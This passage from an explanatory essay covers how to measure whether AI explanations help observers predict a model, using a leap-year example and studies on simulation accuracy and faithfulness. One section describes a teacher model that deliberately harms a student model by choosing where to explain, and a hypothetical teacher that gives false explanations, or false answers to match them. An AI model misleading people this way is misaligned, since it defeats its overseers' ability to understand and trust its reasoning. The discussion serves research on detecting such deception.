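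One remedy is to include more of the teacher's mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced a human study in this way so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true label. Applied to the leap-year example, with equal weight for the teacher's right and wrong answers, this changes the simulation scores a good deal:

| Explanation | Simulation accuracy, original mix (%) | Simulation accuracy, equal weights (%) |
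|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 56 |
| A, the correct rule | 80 | 59 |
| B, the teacher's rule | 94 | 93 |

A's gain falls from 20 points to about 3 because most of it came from the student getting better at the task. The reweighted score no longer estimates how often the student would correctly predict the teacher in ordinary use, so it also helps to report the two groups separately.

Poché and colleagues used language models as the readers and balanced the test sets so that the explained model had answered half the questions correctly. A reader that always gave the gold answer would score 50%. Yet readers that saw only a description of the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. The questions the explained model got right can contribute at most 50 points to that score, so the readers must have reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes without any information about it. Perhaps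 different models misclassify the same texts.

Balancing also doesn't ensure that a reader uses the explanation. On film reviews, the readers gave the gold answer nearly every time, whatever else was in the prompt. Instructing them to simulate the other model generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most clearly in a task with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling the explained model's errors and choosing tasks that readers cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. Their readers had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

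Another option is to use questions without a gold answer, such as the self-driving-car dilemmas that Mayne and colleagues used. Simulation accuracy can still be measured on these questions, although student accuracy is undefined, and a reader cannot raise it by knowing the right answer. A reader can still predict some answers correctly by guessing what most models would choose, so the test needs a comparison without explanations.

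### A misleading teacher and an honest bad rule

An explanation that lowers student accuracy may be deceptive or an honest account of a mistaken belief. Saha and colleagues studied deception by having Flan-T5-XL explain the questions with the lowest expected utility first. The table shows Flan-T5-Large's accuracy on StrategyQA in percent.

| How the teacher chooses | 0% explained | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
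|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Lowest expected utility first | 58.5 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |

The student fell to about the level of guessing when the teacher explained 60% of the questions, even though the teacher wrote ordinary explanations and only chose where to use them. When the teacher explained every question, the order no longer mattered, and the student scored higher than it had unaided. To raise the total that much, the student's score on the last 40% of the questions must have risen by about 29 points on average.

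Choosing questions this way did more harm than putting false facts in the teacher's prompt, which lowered the student's score by at most about 3 points. In that test, though, the teacher chose the questions where it expected to help most.

Saha and colleagues compared the student's answers only with the gold answers. Some of the harmful explanations may have supported the teacher's own wrong answer, which would lower student accuracy but raise simulation accuracy. Others may have supported the right answer so badly that the student chose a different one, which would lower both scores.

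Suppose a stronger student of the leap-year teacher starts with correct answers to 70 of the 80 questions the teacher gets right and 15 of the 20 the teacher gets wrong. Its student accuracy is 85% and its simulation accuracy is 75%. After reading the teacher's honest account of its faulty rule, the student gives the same answers as B's student in the earlier table, so its accuracy falls to 78% and its simulation accuracy rises to 94%. If the teacher instead falsely claims that leap years are those divisible by 3, while still using its own rule to answer, the student might get 40 of the 80 and 13 of the 20 right. Both scores would then fall, accuracy to 53% and simulation accuracy to 47%.

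Using both scores therefore helps distinguish a mistaken teacher from a deceptive one, as long as the teacher's recorded answers are sincere. A teacher that gave false answers to match its false explanation would score very well on simulation.

### Does predicting a model show how it works?

Explanation B is faithful by assumption in this example. With a real model, nobody can look up the rule, and researchers often treat successful prediction as evidence that an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Even if that is true, an explanation that helps with prediction need not be faithful.

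Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify an assumption that would fill this gap, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They don't defend the assumption, but they say that many existing tests rely on it.

Leap years provide a counterexample. A year is divisible by 4 exactly when its last two digits form a number divisible by 4, so a teacher that checks only those digits gives the same answers as one that divides the whole number. Explanation B would predict both teachers' answers perfectly, but if it describes the teacher as dividing the whole number, it is true of only one of them.

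Rudin (2018) gives a higher-stakes example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An observer might conclude that such a model predicts an arrest because the person is Black. This explanation could predict the model's outputs fairly well even if the model never used race. Rudin argues that the news organization ProPublica drew this kind of unsupported conclusion about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, and suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

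Better test questions could expose the rule about race, since some people's race and criminal history would lead to different predictions. No list of years could distinguish the two ways of checking divisibility, so a researcher would have to examine the computation itself. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of a model's outputs measure only whether those outputs are consistent with one another. A favorable result is always provisional, because the next change to the input might reveal an inconsistency.

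A more damaging objection is that an explanation can improve predictions without containing any information about the teacher. Explanation A describes the calendar, not the teacher's reasoning, yet it raises simulation accuracy by 20 points because a student that knows more about leap years will agree more often with a teacher that is usually right. Much of the gain in real experiments could likewise come from information about the task.

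Experiments that swapped explanations between models support this objection for most of the gain. In Mayne and colleagues' work, another model's explanation produced about 90% of the gain, and Hong and Roth also found that most of the benefit of one model's reasoning carried over to predicting other models. But a model's own explanation helped somewhat more, so part of the gain seems to depend on which model wrote the explanation.

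That remaining part is still weak evidence of faithfulness. An explanation can be specific to one model but name something that only accompanies the real cause, as in Rudin's example. Hong and Roth treat faithfulness as a separate quality that their test does not measure.

Student accuracy is no better as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the model at the right times and make better decisions, even though the highlights would never show what the model based its answers on.

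Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a model for similar patients mainly needs good predictions of its outputs. A judge who wants to know whether a risk score used race needs a true account of the computation, and a convincing false one could be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree, separately for different tasks and kinds of input. A simulation gain can inform that judgment for inputs like those tested. It is less informative about models with an incentive to hide their reasoning, because Mayne and colleagues tested models with no clear incentive to misreport and leave open how their results relate to models that do have one.
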